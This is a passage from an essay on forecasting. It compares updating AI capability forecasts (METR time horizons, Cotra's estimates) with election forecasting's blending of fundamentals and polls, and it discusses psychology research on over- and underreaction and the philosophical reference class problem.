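### Level and growth rate

Everything so far concerns the level in February, but most forecasts are about later dates. Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months gives about 11-fold growth, and 3.6 months, the doubling time METR reported in November, gives about 100-fold. Using METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 instead of the trend multiplies the forecast for every later date by 1.7. Choosing the faster growth rate raises the forecast by more than that for any date more than about six months away.

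One early measurement contains very little information about growth. From Opus 4.5's five hours, the slower rate leads to 6.4 hours after two and a half months and the faster one to 8.1. Those are a third of a doubling apart, while the measurement's standard deviation was nearly a full doubling. With the same standard deviations as before, a reading of twelve hours was only about 1.25 times as likely under the faster rate. A forecaster who had thought the faster rate 20% likely should have moved to 24%.

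Waiting helps because the two paths are 1.6 doublings apart after a year, when a single reading on the faster path would be more than three times as likely under the faster rate as under the slower one. So a forecaster can reasonably adjust the level soon after a surprising release but leave the growth rate nearly unchanged until more time has passed, unless she has other evidence about that rate.

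### What Cotra concluded

In March, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of task METR uses, if anyone could still measure it. That is more than four times her January median. If we treat her January range as a bell curve in the number of doublings, it implied about a 1% chance of a time horizon that long.

No reading of the February level explains a change that large. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which came out two weeks after her January forecast, gave three doubling times, depending on the starting year of the data: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With 329 days left between the release of Opus 4.6 and the end of the year, they lead to very different forecasts:

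| Doubling time | Starting from 8 hours | Starting from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (data since 2019) | 26 hours | 38 hours |
| 131 days (data since 2023) | 46 hours | 68 hours |
| 89 days (data since 2024) | 104 hours | 156 hours |

At the fastest rate, even the cautious estimate of eight hours leads to 100 hours, but at the other two rates even an estimate of twelve doesn't. In January she had noticed that recent growth might be faster than the long-run trend and had raised her median to 24 hours as a compromise, which she largely gave up in March.

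Cotra writes that she doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because there are few long tasks, many of their human completion times are estimates, and the best models can already do most of the set. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. She also cited projects outside METR's set in which agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form computers can run) and had ported a large game. Each would have taken a person working alone weeks or months. With ten months of further progress to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

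The 14 solved tasks add no new evidence, because METR's twelve-hour estimate comes from the same attempts. They do show that the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of METR's fitted curve. The outside projects are separate evidence and aren't affected by errors in METR's tasks, but people heard about them because they had worked, and nobody counted the attempts that failed. The projects were also unusually well specified, as Cotra notes, and she thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on work of that kind. They are therefore better evidence about well-specified software work than about the looser tasks in METR's set.

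Cotra had another reason to expect fast growth at long task lengths. A one-hour job such as fixing a single bug is nearly impossible to split between people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long job is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years are already divided among teams. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan a large project and hand out the pieces to others, and the length of the whole project would no longer matter much. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, her argument offers a cause for fast growth, and forecasters need a causal argument when the measurements can't yet distinguish one growth rate from another.

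The twelve-hour result justified a small change to her estimate of the best model's level in February. Her much larger change to the end-of-year forecast depended on the recent growth rate and her argument about long tasks, so it is only as reliable as they are.

### Why people move too far or too little

Few forecasters work out precision weights, and those who judge by eye tend to make predictable mistakes. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky explained much of this pattern in experiments published in 1992. They separated the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is or how credible it is). In a set of coin spins, strength is the proportion of heads and weight is the number of spins.

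Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, includes a draft of the paper with figures that differ from the published ones. In the main experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side it favoured. They saw 12 sets of results, of 3 to 33 spins, each with more heads than tails, and gave their confidence that the coin favoured heads. Whoever came closest to the correct answers won $20.

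The correct answer depends only on the surplus of heads over tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of five therefore gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, whether it comes from 5 heads in 5 spins or 19 in 33. The students' median confidence was 92.5% for 5 heads in 5 spins, 77% for 7 in 9, 64.5% for 11 in 17 and 60% for 19 in 33. Griffin and Tversky estimated that the proportion of heads influenced the answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally.

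So the students updated slightly too much on a small, extreme sample and far too little on a large one with a modest lead. AI forecasters can make similar errors. A startling score based on 19 long tasks is like five heads in a row. Two years of models that are each slightly above the old trend are like 19 heads in 33 spins. Forecasters are more likely to dismiss this second kind of evidence, though taken together it may be the better evidence.

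The students also paid too little attention to what they knew beforehand. In another experiment, some were told there was a one-in-ten chance that a coin favoured heads. After seven heads in ten spins, the correct probability was 36%, but their median estimate was 60%. Others started from a nine-in-ten chance and saw five heads and five tails. They should have stayed at 90%, but their median estimate was also 60%. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In AI forecasting, the closest thing to a base rate is how rarely the trend has changed in the past.

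Earlier experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards had found what looks like the opposite fault, conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs too little. Griffin and Tversky argued that both faults come from attending mostly to the strength of the evidence. This habit leads to underreaction when samples are large and of moderate strength, as they were in Edwards's experiments.

The draft also describes a mistake that bears on trends. Students saw seven heads in 12 spins and estimated the probability that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 54% and their median was 55%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct answer was 95%, but their median rose only to 65%. They had judged how well the results fitted the 60% hypothesis and paid little attention to the alternative.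 Similarly, a forecaster who asks only whether a reading of twelve hours is consistent with a speed-up will find that it is, but may miss that, by the earlier calculation, the old trend predicted that reading almost as well.

Later research broadly supports the idea that people don't adjust enough for how informative evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that people usually know in which direction to revise a belief but not how far. They therefore revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, and the three economists found this in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. (A strong signal, in their sense, is one that should change beliefs a lot, so it covers both of Griffin and Tversky's components.)

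*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reviews surveys of economic and financial forecasters and reports that overreaction is more common than underreaction and grows with the forecast horizon. Underreaction is more common over short horizons and for quantities whose changes tend to persist. Those surveys didn't cover AI. If the pattern carries over, a surprising model release is more likely to push forecasts for 2030 too far than forecasts for the next few months. The 2030 forecasts also depend most on the growth rate, which a single release reveals least about.

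## What election forecasters learned about fundamentals and polls

Election forecasters have the same problem Cotra had in February, but they eventually get a result to check their forecasts against. They have one forecast based on slow-moving conditions and a stream of new measurements that may contradict it. Fundamentals models predict the vote from conditions such as the economy and incumbency, without polls of voting intention. Poll-based models start from what people tell pollsters. Forecasters have argued for decades about how to combine the two, drawing on a public record of past errors.

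### Forecasting without polls

The best-known fundamentals model is "time for change", which the political scientist Alan Abramowitz introduced in 1988. Reuning and Dooley, in a comparison of the 2024 forecasts, list its three inputs: the president's approval rating, economic growth and incumbency. Abramowitz re-estimated the equation as new elections came in, and for 2016 it was

V = 47.3 + 0.107 × A + 0.541 × G + 4.4 × I

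V is the predicted share of the two-party vote (votes for the Democrat or the Republican) for the candidate of the president's party. A is the president's net approval in the middle of the year (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove). G is the economy's annualized growth in the second quarter. I is 1 if a first-term president is running again and 0 otherwise, so a party that has held the presidency for eight years starts 4.4 points worse off than one seeking a second term. A president would need a net approval about 41 points higher to make up for that.

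In 2016 Barack Obama had a net approval of about +6, the economy was growing at 1.2%, and he could not run again. The equation predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 48.6% of the two-party vote. She won 51.1%, although she lost the Electoral College, the state-by-state system that chooses the president. The model missed by 2.5 points without using any information from after July.

An error of that size is normal for this kind of model, but its users often expected better. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argued that most fundamentals forecasts overstate how much we can learn from history. Their own data covered the 16 presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, and modellers have to estimate every coefficient from about that many. Most published forecasts ignored the uncertainty in those coefficients, in the choice of variables, and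 in the step from popular vote to Electoral College. When Lauderdale and Linzer included all three, the 95% interval was about ±7 points nationally and ±10 points in a single state.

Suppose a model forecasts that a candidate will win 52% of the vote. If its 95% interval is ±3 points, she has about a 90% chance of winning the popular vote. Her chance falls to about 71% if the interval is ±7 points.

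Choosing which variables to include is difficult with so few elections to learn from. According to Reuning and Dooley, FiveThirtyEight's 2024 model used 11 economic variables and a rival, Race to the White House, used 10. One included the S&P 500 share index and the other the NASDAQ, and sixteen elections are too few to tell which is right.

The relationships that forecasting models rely on also change. The statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King built a model for the 1992 election that gave Bill Clinton an implausibly high chance of winning Texas. They traced this to a term that raised the predicted vote of southern candidates in the South, a pattern that had fitted earlier elections but no longer held. They could see the mistake before the vote because the model was simple enough for them to examine each part.

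### Why polls swing when results are predictable

Gelman and King are better known for a 1993 paper on why polls used to move so much during presidential campaigns even though political scientists could forecast the result to within a few points months in advance. If campaign events were changing so many votes, conditions that existed before the campaign should not have predicted the outcome.

They argue that early polls measure opinions that voters are still forming. In the summer, many people know little about the candidates and answer according to the latest news. The campaign then teaches them where the candidates stand and reminds them of their party loyalties and how the country is doing. By November, most have settled on the choice that the fundamentals would have predicted, so the result is fairly predictable even though the polls swing beforehand.

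Gelman's post *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) reproduces a graph from that paper. In the last 70 days of the campaign, the polls moved by about 3 points in 1988 and about 9 in 1976. Both elections fit the account, since Michael Dukakis led in the summer of 1988 but lost decisively, and Jimmy Carter's enormous lead in 1976 shrank to a narrow win. A 2014 analysis on an LSE blog also found that noneconomic factors dominate at the start of a campaign and that the economic component grows as the vote approaches.

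Early polls can still be useful if forecasters discount them. In *The Trial-Heat Forecast of the 2008 Presidential Vote*, Campbell recalls that he and Ken Wink tested this in 1990 on Gallup's polls. Taken literally, the polls were poor forecasts until just before the election. The forecasts became much better when the two men used the historical relationship between polls and votes to convert poll numbers into predicted votes, and better again when they added economic growth.

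### How the blend shifts

Modern forecasters continuously update a fundamentals forecast with polls. In 2013 Drew Linzer published a model that started with a fundamentals forecast for each state and moved it toward the state's polls as they accumulated. The Economist, FiveThirtyEight and Silver Bulletin later built public forecasts on similar principles. All of them have to allow for two ways polls can miss the result. Public opinion may move before election day, which the forecaster Nate Silver calls drift, or the polls may be wrong on election day, which he calls error. Only drift shrinks to zero as the vote approaches.

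Suppose a fundamentals forecast gives a candidate 52%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while June polls have her at 48%. The polls' error would be about 2 points on election eve, but five months of possible drift raise it to 5 points in June. Weighting each source by its precision gives the polls 9 / (9 + 25) = 26% of the weight, for a blended forecast of 50.9%. If the polls still have her at 48% on election eve, when their error is 2 points, their weight rises to 9 / (9 + 4) = 69% and the blend falls to 49.2%.

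A sound forecast should not drift in a direction its maker could have predicted, so it looks like a flaw when a candidate's chance of winning the popular vote falls from 64% to 32% while the polls stay the same. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), about the Economist's model, states that, given everything known today, the expected value of tomorrow's probability should equal today's probability. A forecast can swing from 90% to 10%, but a method that often produces such swings has something wrong with it.

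The example is consistent with the rule. Anyone who believed the June blend also expected the polls to rise by about two and a half points by November, because the fundamentals suggested that the June polls were too low. The polls did not change in those five months, which was evidence against the fundamentals forecast, so the forecaster was right to update.

### The 2024 dispute

In July 2024 two public forecasts for President Joe Biden disagreed badly. Silver had founded FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and taken his model with him to Silver Bulletin when he left. His successor at FiveThirtyEight, G. Elliott Morris, had built a new one. Biden had done poorly in a debate with Donald Trump in June, and the polls had moved about 2 points towards Trump since then. FiveThirtyEight's forecast had moved slightly towards Biden. Silver, in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, set out the numbers for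 the national popular vote:

| | Silver Bulletin | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trump by about 2 | Trump by 1.9 |
| Fundamentals | Biden by about 2.5 | Biden by 3.3 |
| Combined forecast | Trump by about 0.6 | Biden by 2.6 |
| Weight on the polls | about 70% | about 15% |
| Biden's chance of winning | 28% | 53% |

The inputs are nearly the same, and almost all of the gap comes from the weights. Silver regarded the fundamentals as a weak prior that a forecaster should be eager to discard once there are enough polls. He objected that Morris had estimated drift from polls going back to 1948, although polls now drift much less because few voters in a polarized country are persuadable. He also found it inconsistent that the fundamentals dominated FiveThirtyEight's forecast when its own chart gave them a wider error range than the polls.

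Gelman, who had worked on the Economist's model, replied in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*. He thought the difference in the fundamentals was minor, since 0.8 points on the lead is only 0.4 points of vote share. He thought the main difference was how much each model allowed the polls to move before November. FiveThirtyEight allowed for swings like the one against Dukakis in 1988, while Silver and the Economist assumed that 2024 would be as stable as other recent elections. Gelman also pointed out that modellers don't set weights such as the 15% directly. They make assumptions about drift and polling error, and the weights follow from those.

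Gelman's point explains why FiveThirtyEight was so uncertain, giving Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more when Silver's model gave 1.4%, but it doesn't fully answer Silver. Under simple precision weighting, the polls would get a 15% weight only if their error were more than twice that of the fundamentals. FiveThirtyEight's chart showed a fundamentals range from about Trump by 20 to Biden by 30, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points on the lead. The standard deviation for the polls would then have to be about 30 points, which is absurd.

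In Wisconsin, something besides the state's polls and fundamentals was affecting the forecast. On election day the polls had Trump ahead by 2.7 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 0.2, but the combined forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3, more than either input did. A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that the model took the national level mainly from the fundamentals and the differences between states mainly from the polls. Under that explanation, a national lead for Biden also put him ahead in Wisconsin, because the polls showed the state voting closer to the country as a whole than it had in recent elections. Gelman also thought that links between states were the most likely cause, though he didn't rule out a bug.

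Gelman wondered whether working at FiveThirtyEight led forecasters to publish wider intervals. When Silver ran the site in August 2020, its 95% interval for Florida spanned 32 points. In 2024, when Morris ran it, Silver criticized its 35-point interval for Pennsylvania as almost certainly too wide. Morris had produced narrower ranges when he worked for the Economist. A famous site has a lot to lose from a confident mistake, and a forecast near 50% is hard to fault.

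Biden withdrew on 21 July, so the election never tested either forecast. By November the public models had converged on nearly equal chances for Trump and Kamala Harris. Silver Bulletin's final forecast gave Harris a 50.015% chance, according to the forecasting question *Will Nate Silver out-predict his forecast in the 2026 elections?* FiveThirtyEight also gave her about 50%, and the Economist gave her 56%. Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points and carried all seven of the main battleground states. A forecast near 50% scores about the same whoever wins, so the result could not change the models' scores much.

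The early fundamentals models did respectably in 2024. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* collects 12 academic forecasts of the presidential race, most of them finished by the end of the summer. Their popular-vote predictions split almost evenly between the candidates. Of those that also forecast the Electoral College, five had Trump winning and three had Harris. A Cornell-led team built one model from presidential approval and economic conditions in each state, using data from at least 100 days before the vote. It predicted that Trump would get 50.3% of the two-party vote, and he got about 50.75%. It also gave him nearly a three-in-four chance of winning. The same approach had missed by about two points in 2020, so some of its accuracy in 2024 was luck.

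There is evidence that combining polls with fundamentals makes forecasts more accurate on average. *Predicting elections*, a study of the four elections from 2004 to 2016, used expert forecasts collected by the PollyVote research project. The typical expert did slightly worse than a simple average of the same day's polls. Combining the polls with a forecast from the fundamentals cut the polls' error by 19%. Four elections is a small sample, but it includes a year when the polls did well and one when they did badly.

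### Errors that all the polls share

On the morning of the 2016 election, several forecasters gave Clinton a 98% or 99% chance of winning. One of them later wrote about her mistake for the Center for Politics and concluded that selling such numbers to the general public was at best a disservice. FiveThirtyEight had the same polls but gave Clinton about a 71% chance. In *The election is coming*, Gelman says one of the 98% forecasts was so high because it made no allowance for the state polls being wrong in the same direction.

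Suppose 20 polls put a candidate at 51.5% on average, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average has a standard error of 0.67 points, which gives her a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. But pollsters use similar methods and fail to reach similar people, so their polls share part of their error. Morris (2026) estimates that the typical error on the lead since 1998 is about 2.8 points, or 1.4 points of vote share, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.75. Including this shared error lowers her chance to 79%, and 200 more polls would barely change that.

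The direction of the shared error is much harder to know than its size. Marc Novicoff notes in the Atlantic that polls underestimated Trump by about three points on average in both 2016 and 2024 (quoted in Political Wire, *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong*, 2026). Polls missed in the same direction in 2020, when House polls had Democrats ahead by about 7 points and they won by 3 (Fisher, *US midterms 2026*, 2026).

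Polls had overstated the Democrats' lead by three points in 2016 and 2024, and many people expected them to do so again in the midterm elections of November 2026. The final polls had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and they are on course to win it by about 14. A forecaster who had subtracted three points from the polls would have predicted a lead of 6 and missed by about eight points instead of five.

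Across all the races he could compare, Morris found that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998. They beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, scored five pollsters on six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, but every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

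Morris thinks most of the miss came from the rules pollsters use to guess who will vote. The people they reached looked politically representative. In his own September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, but his final published poll gave them a lead of only 12. The rules that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst. If he is right, the polls failed at a step many pollsters shared, and interviewing more people would not have helped.

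Fundamentals didn't correct the forecasts either. *ElectIt* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2026) presented three versions of its model side by side: one with no polls, one that added national House polls, and one that added every available poll. When Democrats led the national polls by 8.8 points, it forecast that they would win 54.0% of the two-party vote, a lead of 8 points. History had pulled the forecast slightly below the polls, but Democrats won about 57%. Publishing the versions separately at least lets readers see which source moved the forecast, which they could not see in July 2024.

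### How long it takes to tell who is good

Within days of the 2026 election, Morris, who now runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, scored his own and his rivals' forecasts in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. His model had given Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, Silver Bulletin 96%, the betting markets about 94% and the others between 84% and 93%. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin had given them 82%, FiftyPlusOne 79%, the markets about 76% and the Economist close to even. Democrats won both chambers, so each ranking simply orders the forecasters by how confident they were in a Democratic win.

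A shared polling error in the other direction would have reversed the ranking of the Senate forecasts. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris's estimate, from the morning of the vote, that Democrats would end up with 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as in the last two midterms, and with 50, short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years. They ended up with 56. At 50 seats, Silver Bulletin's Brier score on Senate control would have been 0.67 instead of 0.03, and the Economist's nearly even forecast would have scored best.

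Scores over many races are more informative than the result of one. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a New York Times finding that prediction markets did no better than forecasting models for most of the campaign. The markets did better close to election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores on 16 races of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the betting market. Nearly two fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the forecasters put the Democrat's chances at 52% and the market put them at 43%.

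In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it takes to show that one forecaster is better than another. A forecaster who picks the right presidential winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did over four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the true probability of each result is 89%, a forecaster who knows this would need 2,588 years to be reliably ahead, on the Brier score, of a rival who always says 85%.

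Presidential forecasters also predict every state, which seems to multiply the evidence. Grimmer and colleagues show why it doesn't multiply it by much. If a forecaster predicts N contests in each of T elections, and errors within an election have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of measured accuracy = σ² (1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ² ρ / T

where σ² is the variance of a single hit or miss. As with several METR scores on the same tasks, more contests shrink only the first part. Even with a correlation of only 0.2, the 50 states and the District of Columbia contain about as much information as five unrelated contests.

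They then compared the two schools directly. These are the errors in the two-party vote, in percentage points, for the average of the published fundamentals forecasts and for FiveThirtyEight's last forecast before each vote:

| Year | Average fundamentals forecast | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 1.75 |

Polls were more accurate in the first two elections, and fundamentals in the next two. With two other poll-based forecasters included, the average error was 1.0 for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls. The fundamentals forecasters published weeks or months earlier, which makes their result more impressive. But that result averages ten or more forecasts, which cancels errors that would remain in a single model. The fundamentals average also missed by 5 points in 2000.

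Gelman agrees that there will never be enough elections to rank models on accuracy alone. He suggests checking models for implications that can't be right. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model made Trump less likely to win Alaska, a safe Republican state, if he won New Jersey, a safe Democratic one. Even without an election result, this showed that something was wrong with how the model linked the states.

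### Whether the comparison with AI holds

Election forecasters can give polls more weight over time because the election has a fixed date, and as it approaches, public opinion has less time to change. Some AI forecasts also have a fixed date. Cotra's January forecast, for example, was of the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, so by December the latest measurement should get nearly all the weight. But the questions people care about most usually ask when something will happen, such as the arrival of AGI. With no fixed date, the forecaster remains in the position of an election forecaster in June, who must still allow for a lot of change.

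AI forecasting also differs from election forecasting because AI capabilities grow. A June poll can be used directly as an estimate of the November vote, and it is a good one if nobody changes their mind. To estimate December's time horizon from June's, a forecaster has to multiply June's figure by half a year of growth, and she gets the growth rate mostly from the structural prior. Precision weighting therefore carries over well only to estimating how capable AI is today.

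Gelman and King's explanation implies that early polls deserve a discount because voters later drift towards what the fundamentals predict. Nothing comparable pulls a surprising AI model back to the trend line. If the February measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 was too high, later measurements should correct it, but if the model really could do those tasks, it kept that ability and its successors started from there. The only reason to adjust a surprising AI result towards the trend is therefore that the measurement may be wrong. This is a good reason when the error bars are as wide as METR's, but it gets weaker with every independent confirmation.

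Within weeks of an election, the official count settles the result to a fraction of a point. Pollsters can therefore tell that they typically miss by about 2.8 points, and election modellers can make a defensible estimate of the error that polls share. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the final count. METR's later estimates of a model's time horizon come from another set of tasks, which may also be off, so nobody knows how large the error is across the tasks as a whole. For broader forecasts, even the question may be unclear. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The prediction came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

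AI forecasters get new benchmark results every few weeks, while a presidential forecaster waits four years for the next election. But models from the same period share chips and training methods and are often tested on the same tasks, so their results tend to move together, much as states share a national swing. In Grimmer and colleagues' terms, AI has a large N (many results per period) and a small T (few periods). The fast growth that followed the first reasoning models in 2024 is one episode, however many models and benchmarks showed it. Unlike election forecasters, many AI forecasters are also predicting an event that has never happened.

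The last difference is how closely the measurement matches the outcome being forecast. Pollsters ask people how they will vote, which is close to what the forecast is about, yet one mistaken assumption about turnout still moved the 2026 polls by several points. A benchmark score is that close to its target only when the forecast is about the benchmark itself. When the forecast is about how much work AI will take over, the score is more like the economic growth figure in Abramowitz's equation, because someone has to estimate how it relates to the outcome. Abramowitz could estimate that relationship from more than a dozen elections.

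## How to choose a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a probability for a new case. Abramowitz could estimate his equation because everyone agrees on which past events were presidential elections. There is no such agreement about which past cases to use when estimating the probability of AGI by 2036. A forecaster could compare AGI with other ambitious engineering goals, with unsolved problems in mathematics, or with the few inventions that changed how most people work, and each comparison gives a different probability. Philosophers have argued about how to choose a reference class since the nineteenth century.

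### One person, many death rates

The logician John Venn gave an early example of conflicting reference classes in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should move there.

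*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a life insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. To use made-up numbers, the chance might be 2 in 1,000 for women her age, 6 in 1,000 for smokers her age and 1 in 1,000 for marathon runners her age. Alice belongs to all three groups, and the insurer can't look up the death rate for people exactly like her because there aren't any.

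### The proposed rules

The classic rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates it with a dachshund named Flint. If we know that 5% of all dogs have fleas, but also have a reliable figure for dachshunds, we should use the dachshund figure to estimate the chance that Flint has fleas.

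The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn imagines that we have no data on how long dachshunds live, but know that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years. Flint, a dachshund, is both a small dog and a boarhound. Reichenbach would wait for better data before making a forecast. Thorn thinks it is reasonable to make a vague forecast now, that Flint's chance of living that long is between 40% and 60%.

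Taken literally, the rule also leads to the class that contains only Flint. In that class the frequency of reaching twelve is either 0% or 100%, and we don't know which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed that a narrower class should override a broader one only when what we know about its frequency conflicts with what we know about the broader class's frequency. If 25% of Californians have a degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% of them do, we can still use 25% for someone from San Diego. Thorn argues that Kyburg's test permits some inferences that it should block, and he proposes a stricter test that uses expected frequencies.

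A third difficulty is that anyone can invent a narrow class that guarantees the answer they want. For example, the class containing Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve is narrower than "dachshunds", but by definition almost none of its members reach twelve. Thorn points out that someone can do this for any forecast, so Reichenbach's rule needs a further test of which statistics are relevant.

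The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no way of dividing it changes the probability. If smokers die at a different rate from non-smokers, "women of Alice's age" is not homogeneous and the insurer has to divide it further. Roth and Tolbert object that no one could recognise this ideal class. Its definition covers every possible division, and a finite amount of data can test only some of them.

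Even so, Thorn defends inferring probabilities from frequencies. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors do it routinely, and he says that critics who treat the reference class problem as fatal usually do little more than describe it. His defence helps most when several classes have good statistics and the forecaster must choose between them, but forecasters of new technologies more often have a narrow class with very few members.

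When a narrow and a broad reference class give different success rates, forecasters can combine them using the same precision weights as for time horizons. Suppose six of ten closely similar projects succeeded, a rate of 60% with a standard error of about 15 points, while 30% succeeded in a broader class of a thousand. If narrow classes like this one typically differ from the broad rate by about 10 points, the narrow class gets a weight of about 0.3, and the combined estimate is 39%. Forecasters then don't have to choose one class, but they still have to judge how much narrow classes usually differ from the broad rate.

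### Why a different theory of probability doesn't help

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises in some form for every theory of probability informative enough to guide action, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event happens, so it depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. If "AGI by 2036" and "no AGI by 2036" count as equally possible, the chance is one half. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten decades or never, the chance for the next decade is one eleventh. Logical theories define probability as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, which depends on the evidence included and the language used to describe it. Propensity theories define it as the tendency of a repeatable set-up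 to produce an outcome, so the forecaster has to decide which features of the set-up must stay the same in each repetition.

Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. The most permissive of them require only that a person's beliefs fit together, so they accept any number for John Smith's chances in Madeira and need no reference class. Hájek calls these accounts "no-theory theories" and objects that they give us no reason to rely on the number. Once subjectivists add a requirement, such as that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which objective facts should determine it.

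Hájek separates a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical version asks what John Smith's probability of doing well in Madeira really is, given that it seems to change with how we describe him. Hájek thinks this question rests on a mistake, because a probability is always conditional on something, much as a speed is always relative to something. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

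That leaves the epistemological version of the problem, deciding which of these probabilities Smith should act on. He still has to choose whether to move, and knowing that the probabilities are different quantities doesn't tell him which one to use. An AI forecaster has the same problem. The chance of AGI given that a serious research field is working on it can consistently differ from the chance given that it would transform society, but a person planning for AGI has to use some number.

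### Many forecasts or one

Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem eases when someone makes many forecasts of the same kind. They consider a hospital with two statistical models that predict which patients will have to return within twelve weeks. The models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about many patients.

The hospital can group the patients for whom model A's prediction is well above model B's. Suppose A's predictions for this group average 30%, B's average 20%, and 29% of the group return. The two averages can't both be right, and B's is too low, so the hospital raises B's predictions for these patients. This lowers B's Brier score. The hospital then does the same for another group on which the models disagree. Each correction lowers at least one model's score by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must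 eventually stop. At that point, the models give similar predictions for almost all patients.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 cases would be enough to make two reasonably good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. The number doesn't grow with the amount of information recorded about each patient. But the method only compares predictions with outcomes for groups, so even when the models agree about a patient, the data can't confirm that the probability they agree on is correct for that patient.

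Some AI forecasters are partly in the hospital's position. Those who predict benchmark scores for dozens of new models can check whether their forecasts run too high or too low for a particular group of models. But the mathematics assumes that the cases are independent and that new ones resemble the old, and AI results from the same period are not independent.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is about a single event. One forecaster might give AGI by 2036 a 4% chance and another 15%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first forecast will have given that outcome only about 1.1 times the probability that the second did, which is almost no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them now means arguing about the reference classes they used.

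### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned to ask about reference classes while helping to write a school course on decision making. His team members' private estimates of how long they would need ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the curriculum expert among them how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The team finished eight years later.

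In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a management scholar, called the team's first approach the inside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far, while one taking the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people naturally take the inside view and so tend to overlook the many ways plans go wrong.

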